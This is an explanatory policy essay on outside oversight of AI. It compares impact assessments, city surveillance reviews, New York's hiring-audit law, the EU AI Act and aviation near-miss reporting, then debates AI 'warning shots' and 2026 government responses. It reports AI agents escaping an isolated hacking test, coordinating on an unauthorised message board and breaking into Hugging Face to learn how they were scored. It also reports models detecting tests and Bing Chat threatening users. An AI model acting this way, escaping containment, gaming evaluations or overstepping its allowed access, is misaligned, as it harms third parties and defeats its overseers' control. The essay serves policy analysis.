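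Oakland's council used this power to ban the city's use of face recognition in July 2019, six months before police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, and to ban predictive policing in January 2021. Seattle's council has mostly approved what departments asked for, sometimes with tighter rules on use. In 2024 Seattle's mayor dropped a plan for gunshot sensors, but his office said the reason was the budget. The council then approved street cameras and software for a police monitoring centre, despite objections from its own advisory group. In December 2025 Oakland's council also overrode its commission to approve a contract for a large network of number-plate cameras. Councils can choose not to use their power to refuse, and voters worried about crime may want them to approve these systems.

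These reviews can also miss the software. Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, found that Seattle employees sometimes didn't realise that a technology under review relied on an algorithm. A council that doesn't know about an algorithm can't ask about its error rate.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, a law on hiring software, since July 2023. An employer may use a program to score or rank candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates ten business days before using the program.

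The auditor compares how often the program selects people from each group. If the program passes 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's, a figure called the impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish 0.6 and keep using the program, though this would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue for discrimination.

Few employers have posted the bias audits and notices to candidates that New York City's Local Law 144 requires of those it covers. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job-seekers would, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only programs that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its program does. An employer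 that gets a bad audit result can conclude that the law never applied to it. Outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such program from one that is hiding its audit, so the researchers called this "null compliance".

The city's consumer and worker protection department can demand more than a student can, but it mostly waited for complaints. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the department had received two complaints in two years. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Complaints were a poor guide because rejected candidates seldom know that a program was involved.

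### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI somewhat like lifts or medical devices, which makers must show are safe before selling them. The strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, welfare, policing and border control, and AI that performs a safety function in certain products. Before sale, the provider must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of the training data, test the system's accuracy, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for a person to intervene. The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system meets the rules, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database.

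For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. An outside body takes part mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check. Canada also relies on self-assessment, but here it is backed by much stronger enforcement. National authorities can demand the documentation and, in some circumstances, the source code. They can order a system off the market, and breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

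These duties have not yet been tried on a high-risk system. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, largely because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. The delay also increases the number of exempt systems, because a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must eventually comply even without such a change.

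### How aviation got its near-miss reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

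The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts remove the names, send back a slip as proof of the report, warn the FAA of urgent hazards and publish the anonymous accounts. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation some other way, it still records the violation but normally waives the penalty, provided that the person reported within ten days, broke the rule unintentionally and has no recent violations. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents, but they give pilots a selfish reason to report other mistakes.

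The system has collected more than two million reports, and has made airlines and the FAA aware of confusing charts, procedures and cockpit displays. Nobody knows how many accidents this prevented, and because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. A report changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. In November 2018, between the two 737 MAX crashes, a captain reported that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The captain was right about the manual. Other pilots described the nose dropping while the autopilot was on, but those incidents probably had a cause other than MCAS, which does not work with the autopilot on.

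### Reporting systems proposed for AI

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written after Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on AI in September 2024, recommends a similar reporting system, run by the government. Developers would have to report certain harms, and users could do so voluntarily. The list of reportable harms would start short, so that serious reports don't get lost among trivial ones, and officials would lengthen it as they learned. Reports would go to whichever agency already had authority over the matter, so the system wouldn't have to wait for a new AI regulator.

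Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to report even when they are required to, as some evidence on vaccine reactions suggests, and that safe harbours like aviation's can help. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers that break no law, and for outside researchers, because many AI companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety testing. They suggest that a developer could escape some compulsory reporting by testing its product well before release and publishing a summary. This seems mistaken, because reports are most useful for faults that testing missed, such as the one in ArriveCAN, which 1,800 tests failed to find.

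Even complete reports would not show how risky a system is without a measure of how much people use it. If reported accidents double while use triples, the accident rate has fallen by a third. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the lack of usage data as the main weakness of databases built from news stories. They tested the problem on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database had 75 self-driving car incidents from mid-2014 to early 2025, with none in 57% of the months and an average reporting delay of 170 days. Nobody counts how often people use deepfake tools for fraud, so the researchers estimated use from the number of programmers who had bookmarked the software on GitHub.

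They conclude that no statistical model can turn such data into a reliable measure of risk. They propose that a panel of experts instead place each type of harm in one of six phases, much as health officials describe an epidemic. The phases run from no known cases, through rapid growth, to rare and under control, and each would have a suggested response, such as closer monitoring, compulsory reporting or audits. This could work well for fraud or minor collisions, which happen often enough to show a trend. It would be much less useful for a rare disaster, which might stay in the "no known cases" phase until it happened.

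Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined whether existing duties leave any evidence when AI systems fail. They used a program to search news reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, drawn from the same database, for evidence of nine duties in the AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary American framework.

| Finding | Share of incidents |
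|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after sale | 77.1% |
| Somebody recalled, suspended or withdrew the system | 57.5% |
| Evidence of a data protection impact assessment | 0.4% |
| Outsiders found the fault | 95.0% |

The Act did not exist for most of the period, and its high-risk duties still don't apply. The first figure therefore doesn't show mass law-breaking, even though Mumtaz and colleagues label those incidents "non-compliant". The 0.4% is also weak evidence, since a journalist writing about a faulty chatbot has little reason to mention whether the company completed an assessment.

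In the study, 87.5% of the incidents that organisations detected themselves showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, against 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. This comparison is close to circular, because how a fault was detected was one of the criteria for judging compliance. Organisations detected only 24 of the incidents themselves, and the study acknowledges that faults a company catches and repairs quietly never reach the database. That omission also limits the finding that outsiders detected 95% of the faults, which shows how the public learns about AI failures, not how often internal checks prevent them.

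### When a check changes a decision

| Instrument | Who can refuse or stop the system | Who gets inside access | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessments | The department itself; the Treasury Board at Level IV | Expert reviewers, above Level I | The completed questionnaire | Internal discipline |
| Seattle and Oakland | The city council | Council and advisers, through the department's report | The report and the vote | Lawsuits |
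| New York's hiring law | Nobody, over a biased result | An auditor the employer pays | A summary, if the employer accepts that the law applies | Up to $1,500 per violation |
| EU high-risk duties | National authorities, after sale | The same authorities, on request | A database entry | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Aviation near-miss reports | The FAA, separately | NASA's analysts, through the reports | Anonymous accounts | None; reporting earns protection |

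The power to refuse a system seems to matter most. Oakland's bans are the only decisions in these cases that clearly kept a technology out of use before it had harmed anybody there. Similarly, *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises an argument by Jacob Metcalf and others that an impact assessment is effective only if an outside forum can compel the developer to make changes. But such power is of little use to somebody who doesn't know how the system works. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but approved it without knowing how much MCAS had changed.

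An inspector with access to documents can find faults even without the power to order a repair. In May 2026 the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reported on a service that will use facial recognition to check people's identity online. The auditor read documents the ministry already had and found gaps in the supplier's own test reports that the ministry had not dealt with. An auditor can only recommend changes, so any fix depends on the ministry and on whether anybody keeps asking.

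The size of a penalty may matter less than the chance of facing one. Each fine in New York is small, but every day of illegal use is a separate violation, so a year of it could cost an employer about $500,000. An employer that expected the city to check would take that seriously, but with two complaints in two years, employers had little reason to expect a check.

Publication is the easiest of these features to provide and the easiest to reduce to a formality, because a department can publish a form that nobody has to read. It helped in Canada where the readers were lawyers whose clients had something at stake. Das and colleagues warn that Canada's AI register makes systems visible without giving people a way to contest decisions, since its entries describe the technology but include little about the staff who use it or how free they are to disagree.

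These comparisons may still understate the value of impact assessments. If a department fills in the questionnaire, sees a high score and drops the project, it has found a fault in time, but it doesn't have to publish anything because the system was never finished. Canada could find out how often this happens by requiring departments to publish assessments of abandoned projects.

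## Would a serious AI incident bring oversight in time?

When a check relies on developers to look for faults in their own systems, outsiders may first learn of a serious fault from an accident. Some people who worry about AI therefore hope that oversight will follow a warning shot, an incident serious enough to show a danger but limited enough to recover from. Others expect governments to misread such an incident or respond too late. The disagreement is mainly about frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

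### Failing small first

The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. AI systems will fail in small ways before they fail in serious ones.
2. Outsiders will notice the small failures.
3. Governments will respond with effective oversight, as they did for aircraft and drugs.
4. They will do so before a failure that nobody can recover from.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that small failures come first because organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down long before giving it power over anything important.

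This is persuasive for a system that is clumsy in all conditions, but less so for one whose fault appears only in unusual ones. The old code in Knight Capital's router did no harm for nine years. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI.

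Whether outsiders would notice is more doubtful. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no binding duty to report a near miss. Where countries rely on reporting duties written for other events, such as data breaches or service outages, a serious AI incident that falls outside those duties may go unreported. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines near misses but lets the provider decide whether one is important enough to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two incidents from May and June 2026, at the code library RubyGems and an Australian government health portal, that became known only later.

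Suppose there are ten small failures for every serious one, in random order, and outsiders notice half of the small ones. That makes five noticed small failures for each serious one, so the chance that a noticed small failure comes before the first serious one is 5 in 6, or 83%. If outsiders notice only one small failure in 20, the chance drops to 1 in 3.

The comparison with aircraft and drugs also leaves out failures that didn't lead to oversight. The poisonings of 1937 led to a drug safety law partly because Congress already had a bill. In 1930, adulterated ginger extract had injured far more people without changing policy. Regulators or governments acted on about 17% of the entries in two databases of AI incidents.

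### Smoke under the door

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, doubts that people will ever agree it is time to act. His essay *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but in five of eight groups of three, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If the students in a group had decided independently, all three would have ignored the smoke less than 2% of the time.

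Yudkowsky explains that each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, so everyone saw calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

He argues that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, because people will be able to dispute every sign of it. Even the inventors of earlier technologies misjudged how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and the two of them achieved it two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

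The essay is about how near AGI is, not about accidents, and a crash with victims is harder to explain away than a clever program. But people can still disagree about what an accident means. The writer Gwern, quoted in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, says a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He had in mind Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in 2023. Some people took this as an early sign of danger, others as a minor bug. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025).

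The online discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* includes one proposal for an incident that would be hard to dismiss. Developers would catch a capable model getting around security measures in a way that made sense only as an attempt to escape. Such an incident would probably convince many AI researchers, but legislators might care more about whether anybody had been hurt.

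Oversight can come without universal agreement, however. Using powers they already had, regulators in China grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA was still saying it had no data to act on, and regulators in California barred Waymo from freeways before anyone was injured.

Governments could also agree in advance which test result or incident would lead to which action, much as people rehearse for a fire. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve AI companies published or updated safety plans in 2025, some of which set conditions of this kind. But the companies choose these conditions themselves, and there is no established process for outsiders to confirm that a developer is taking only acceptable risks.

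### The pandemic as a practice run

Even if everyone agreed that something terrible had happened, governments might respond badly. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) uses COVID-19 as a test. In early 2021, Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told colleagues to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI. He thought governments should at least ban gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a pathogen more infectious or dangerous in order to study it.

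He argued that if governments could not restrict the research after the pandemic, they would not manage the much harder task of restricting AI. The pandemic had cost trillions of dollars and, by his count, killed tens of millions of people, so nobody could miss it. Few people had a financial interest in the research, whereas enormous sums depend on AI. By 2022 he thought that he and his allies had achieved "approximately nothing".

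COVID-19 is an imperfect test, because nobody has established whether the virus came from a laboratory. That made restricting laboratories a less obvious response than grounding an aircraft model that had crashed twice. In May 2025, over five years after the pandemic began, President Trump ordered a suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy. The order applied only to research with federal funding.

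A reader of Soares's post offered counterexamples, including the year 2000 computer repairs, asteroid tracking, and an American programme to secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War. These show that governments can act before a disaster. But the year 2000 fault had a known date, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, so officials had much less to argue about than they have with AI. The same reader cited the strong response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Birkland thinks that response also weakened American preparation for natural disasters, so the example partly supports Soares.

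Soares considers two reasons for hope. Governments may not need to do anything very large or precise, or advisers who understand the danger may be more senior by the next crisis. He has some sympathy for the second, and research on disasters supports a version of it. Engineers who kept working on earthquake policy between earthquakes had proposals ready when Congress became interested. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes a similar point from personal experience. Its author had spent years working out what advances in AI would mean, and so knew what to do when ChatGPT appeared.

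An incident could also persuade a government that AI is powerful and that the government needs more of it. At a Senate hearing after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead, as Liu reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

### Preparing to absorb the damage

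Narayanan and Kapoor also think experts are unlikely to agree about AI risk, but conclude that governments should choose measures that will help no matter which experts turn out to be right. They distrust rules made in advance because it is hard to know what AI will do before people use it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, wherever it starts.

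In a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to powerful models would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only that far behind the best closed ones. Their main precedent is computer security. Software makers dealt with the spread of malicious programs by paying outsiders to report flaws, automating their testing, and getting better at distributing fixes, not by restricting access to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this was painful, since 15-year-olds could bring down large shopping sites, and that the arrival of AI will not be smooth by default.

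*AI is not normal technology* objects that gradual early effects don't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. A more practical difficulty is that resilience also has to be built before the harm. A hospital must repair its computers before an attack, and voters notice that about as little as flood defences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming, and warn that governments that neglect it may have to take harsher and less effective action later.

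Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk that it causes a catastrophe "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. But astronomers could resolve it because they had telescopes and kept looking. If observation could settle how dangerous AI is, that is a good reason to require developers to let outsiders observe it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and other policies that would produce evidence.

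### Rules that produce the evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that officials who demand proof of harm before regulating may never get it. Developers hold much of the evidence about their models and can publish the parts that suit them. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If companies won't record or disclose the evidence without regulation, officials who wait for it could wait indefinitely.

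Casper and colleagues propose separating limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work. Food law has both kinds, such as bans on ingredients and requirements for nutrition labels. Thin evidence is a reason to require the label, even if it may also be a reason to postpone a ban. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registering frontier models, independent risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of these fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

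Casper and colleagues expect companies to complain about cost, and reply that the leading developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures on the list. They also accept that the information might lead to stricter rules later, but only if it persuaded people that those rules were needed. This is a good answer to the fear of overreach. Their answer on cost is less complete, because the consolidated audit trail, which was also a rule for gathering information, cost over four times its estimate. New York's hiring audits show that disclosure can achieve little when companies decide for themselves whether a duty applies, though Casper and colleagues do insist on outside scrutiny of the documents.

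Their comparison with tobacco is weaker. They print unattributed statements about AI, tobacco and climate change and invite readers to guess which is which. The statements sound alike, but the tobacco industry's misuse of calls for more evidence doesn't make every such call dishonest.

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Collingridge worried that a technology would become hard to change by the time people understood it. With AI, developers may also have replaced a model by the time evidence about it emerges. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had to start publishing updates between annual reports.

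As with Collingridge's dilemma, waiting is much harder to justify for reporting and inspection than for bans. *Radical Optionality* likewise favours preparing governments for many possible futures, because nobody knows which abilities or dangers advanced AI will have.

### What investigators had in the past

Investigators of earlier failures usually had more than one to study. They worked out what was wrong with the Therac-25 over the course of six overdoses, and regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. AI systems will fail repeatedly in common ways, such as giving false answers and botching tasks. Their faults are also easier to reproduce than a radiation machine's, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times. This won't work as well if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

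The harm in those cases was also limited enough for people to withdraw the product and carry on. Airlines could park their aircraft, and the FDA could send inspectors to collect the poisonous medicine of 1937. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, as Bengio and colleagues note.

Once investigators had found the fault in a machine, responsibility was fairly clear, because one company had usually built it. AI harms are difficult to trace to a design choice, and several parties may share the blame, including the model's developer, the company that built a product on it, and the user. If a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's computers, most people will blame the criminal, and perhaps the hospital. Like Robodebt, and unlike a plane crash, AI misuse may therefore have many separate victims and no visible common cause.

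Finally, the systems stayed the same for years, so what an investigator learned about one 737 MAX applied to the whole fleet. AI developers change their models much more often, although successive models may share training methods and therefore faults. Many products also rely on the same few models, so one undiscovered fault can affect all of those products at once, and finding it can protect many people.

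### Seven models later

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, about one model every two months. At that pace, a developer would release seven more models during the 14-month median response lag in the historical cases, and about 18 during the three-year median warning lag.

The new models are also more capable. According to Bengio and colleagues, the length of programming task that AI agents could reliably complete rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour during 2025. If that length kept tripling every year, it would grow about 3.6-fold in 14 months. A rule based on what agents could do at the time of the incident would be badly out of date when it took effect.

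Some rules stay useful longer than others as technology changes. The Market Access Rule covers an order regardless of which program sent it, and a duty to report accidents can cover models that don't exist yet. A rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power is more likely to become outdated, because developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the model answers.

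Officials responded fastest in the Uber, Therac-25 and 737 MAX cases, with lags that would fit between two or three releases, but they relied on powers they already had. In July 2026, members of the US House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, as Baeza Garcia reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). But two months later, neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to regulate, even though AI companies themselves were warning of the dangers, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

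### When late oversight still helps

Suppose an AI system would do the same amount of harm every month for ten years, and that oversight would stop it completely. Oversight that began after 14 months would still prevent 88% of the harm, and oversight that began after four years would prevent 60%. These shares would be larger if more people used the system each year, because more of the harm would come later. Late oversight is therefore well worth having for unfair hiring decisions, false debts, fraud and most road accidents, although it cannot undo earlier harm such as deaths.

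Oversight that follows an incident is much less useful if most of the harm comes from that one event. Oversight after the release of an engineered pathogen might prevent a second release, but it would do little about the first. The same is true if somebody publishes a model that gives novices real help with such a weapon. If AI systems came to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it, regulators might have no later chance to act. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

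For these dangers, the useful warnings are near misses and demonstrations of what a model can do. They are also the easiest to dismiss because nobody has been hurt, and companies seldom have a legal duty to report near misses.

### What each view predicts

| View | Expected after a serious but recoverable incident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | Binding outside oversight of the danger within a year or two | Several serious incidents, followed only by hearings and voluntary promises |
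| No fire alarm (Yudkowsky's argument, extended to accidents) | Experts and officials still disagree about whether it shows a wider danger | Broad agreement on what the incident means |
| Failed practice run (Soares) | Much attention, but weak or misdirected measures | An effective restriction adopted over strong commercial opposition |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Better defences keep the damage limited; where governments neglected them, pressure grows for emergency controls | Severe damage despite serious investment in defences |
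| Evidence needs rules (Casper and colleagues) | Authorities learn more, and sooner, where companies already had to report | Reporting duties make no difference to what authorities learn |

Some of these predictions will take longer to test than others. If governments respond to the Hugging Face break-in at the median historical pace, binding oversight would begin around September 2027, so its absence at the end of 2026 would be only weak evidence against the hopeful view. Readers can already check whether authorities learned of the incidents from a company's report or from someone else.

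## How did governments respond to dangerous AI capabilities and incidents in 2026?

At the start of 2026, only a few governments had any outside check on frontier models. The oldest was Britain's, where a government body now called the AI Security Institute has tested models for dangerous abilities since 2023, sometimes before their release. The institute does not build or sell models, so it is independent of the companies that do, but it tests their models by agreement. A developer can refuse to share a model, or release one regardless of the test results.

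California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, was stronger as written. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, and the largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send Cal OES a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

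*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind the law. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say. But an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that legislators removed much of the checking to satisfy opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

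New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. Illinois has since enacted one too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. This was a capability demonstration, since no one was known to have used the model in an attack. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what they said and did after the announcement. On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409.

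The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the order works. National security agencies build a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as "covered". Participating developers give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. This presumably gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers can use the same model to find them.

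The order is the year's best counterexample to the claim that governments wait for a failure before acting, because the administration issued it within about two months of a demonstration and before any known harm. But developers take part voluntarily, and the public can't see the standard they have to meet.

The Federation's main criticism is that the NSA director both sets that standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard, because they take no money from developers. This would help, but these centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA.

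### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Some agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. KQED points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion with its testing.

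METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the aim as essentially to steal the answers to the test, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored it. Locking the answers away would not stop an agent that was after the scoring rules.

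METR is an outsider with no legal right to a company's records, so its investigation had to rely on what OpenAI was willing to show it. The investigation therefore doesn't count as independent oversight in the sense used here.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in, and that executives had called for faster testing. If that is right, the concerns stayed inside the organisation that ran the system, as David Mason's advice on Robodebt did.

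Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, and Fortune reported that most dated from May or June.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If the government had known in June and told the public, others would have had a specific warning about a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

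### A reporting duty that did not apply

California's reporting duty was in force in July, but it did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, which the public found out about because the company chose to disclose it. Jonathan Snow, a senior official at the emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

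The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that causes death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage

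The break-in injured nobody. The Act also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Someone could argue that the July agents came close to this, but the state did not treat the incident that way.

California had a law before the failure, but most of its reporting requirements applied only if someone was hurt. An equivalent rule for aviation would make airlines report crashes but not near misses.

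Legislators had considered a broader reporting duty in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, now says the narrower law was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. The July break-in would probably have qualified. The June breach might have too, and a report on it would have been more useful because it would have come first.

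In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would leave out an agent that switched off its own developer's monitoring without accessing anyone else's computers. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed serious-incident reporting among the things California needed to fix.

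### Bills without a vote

Two bills appeared in Congress on 23 July. One was the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill on shutting down dangerous models. *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) names its sponsors as Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican.

The second was the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's text came from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft the two had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. So, like the American drug law of 1938, it was partly written before the event that made it urgent.

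In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Other senators had their own bills. John Kennedy wanted a kill switch, Bernie Sanders a ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley a safety law, but Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

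On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen urged the Senate not to rely on promises. Its letter, also signed by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. That day Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September.

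Disagreements over state laws and competition with China made it harder to agree on a federal law. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. The fear of losing the lead to China had also divided senators at the hearing Liu covered. That fear is some reason to oppose limits on how fast companies may improve their models, since an American law would not bind Chinese developers. A duty to report break-ins is much harder to oppose on those grounds, because reporting one takes a few days of someone's time.

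### An order about a word, and an accord

On 29 September, Trump signed another executive order on AI, replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order binds federal agencies but provides no oversight.

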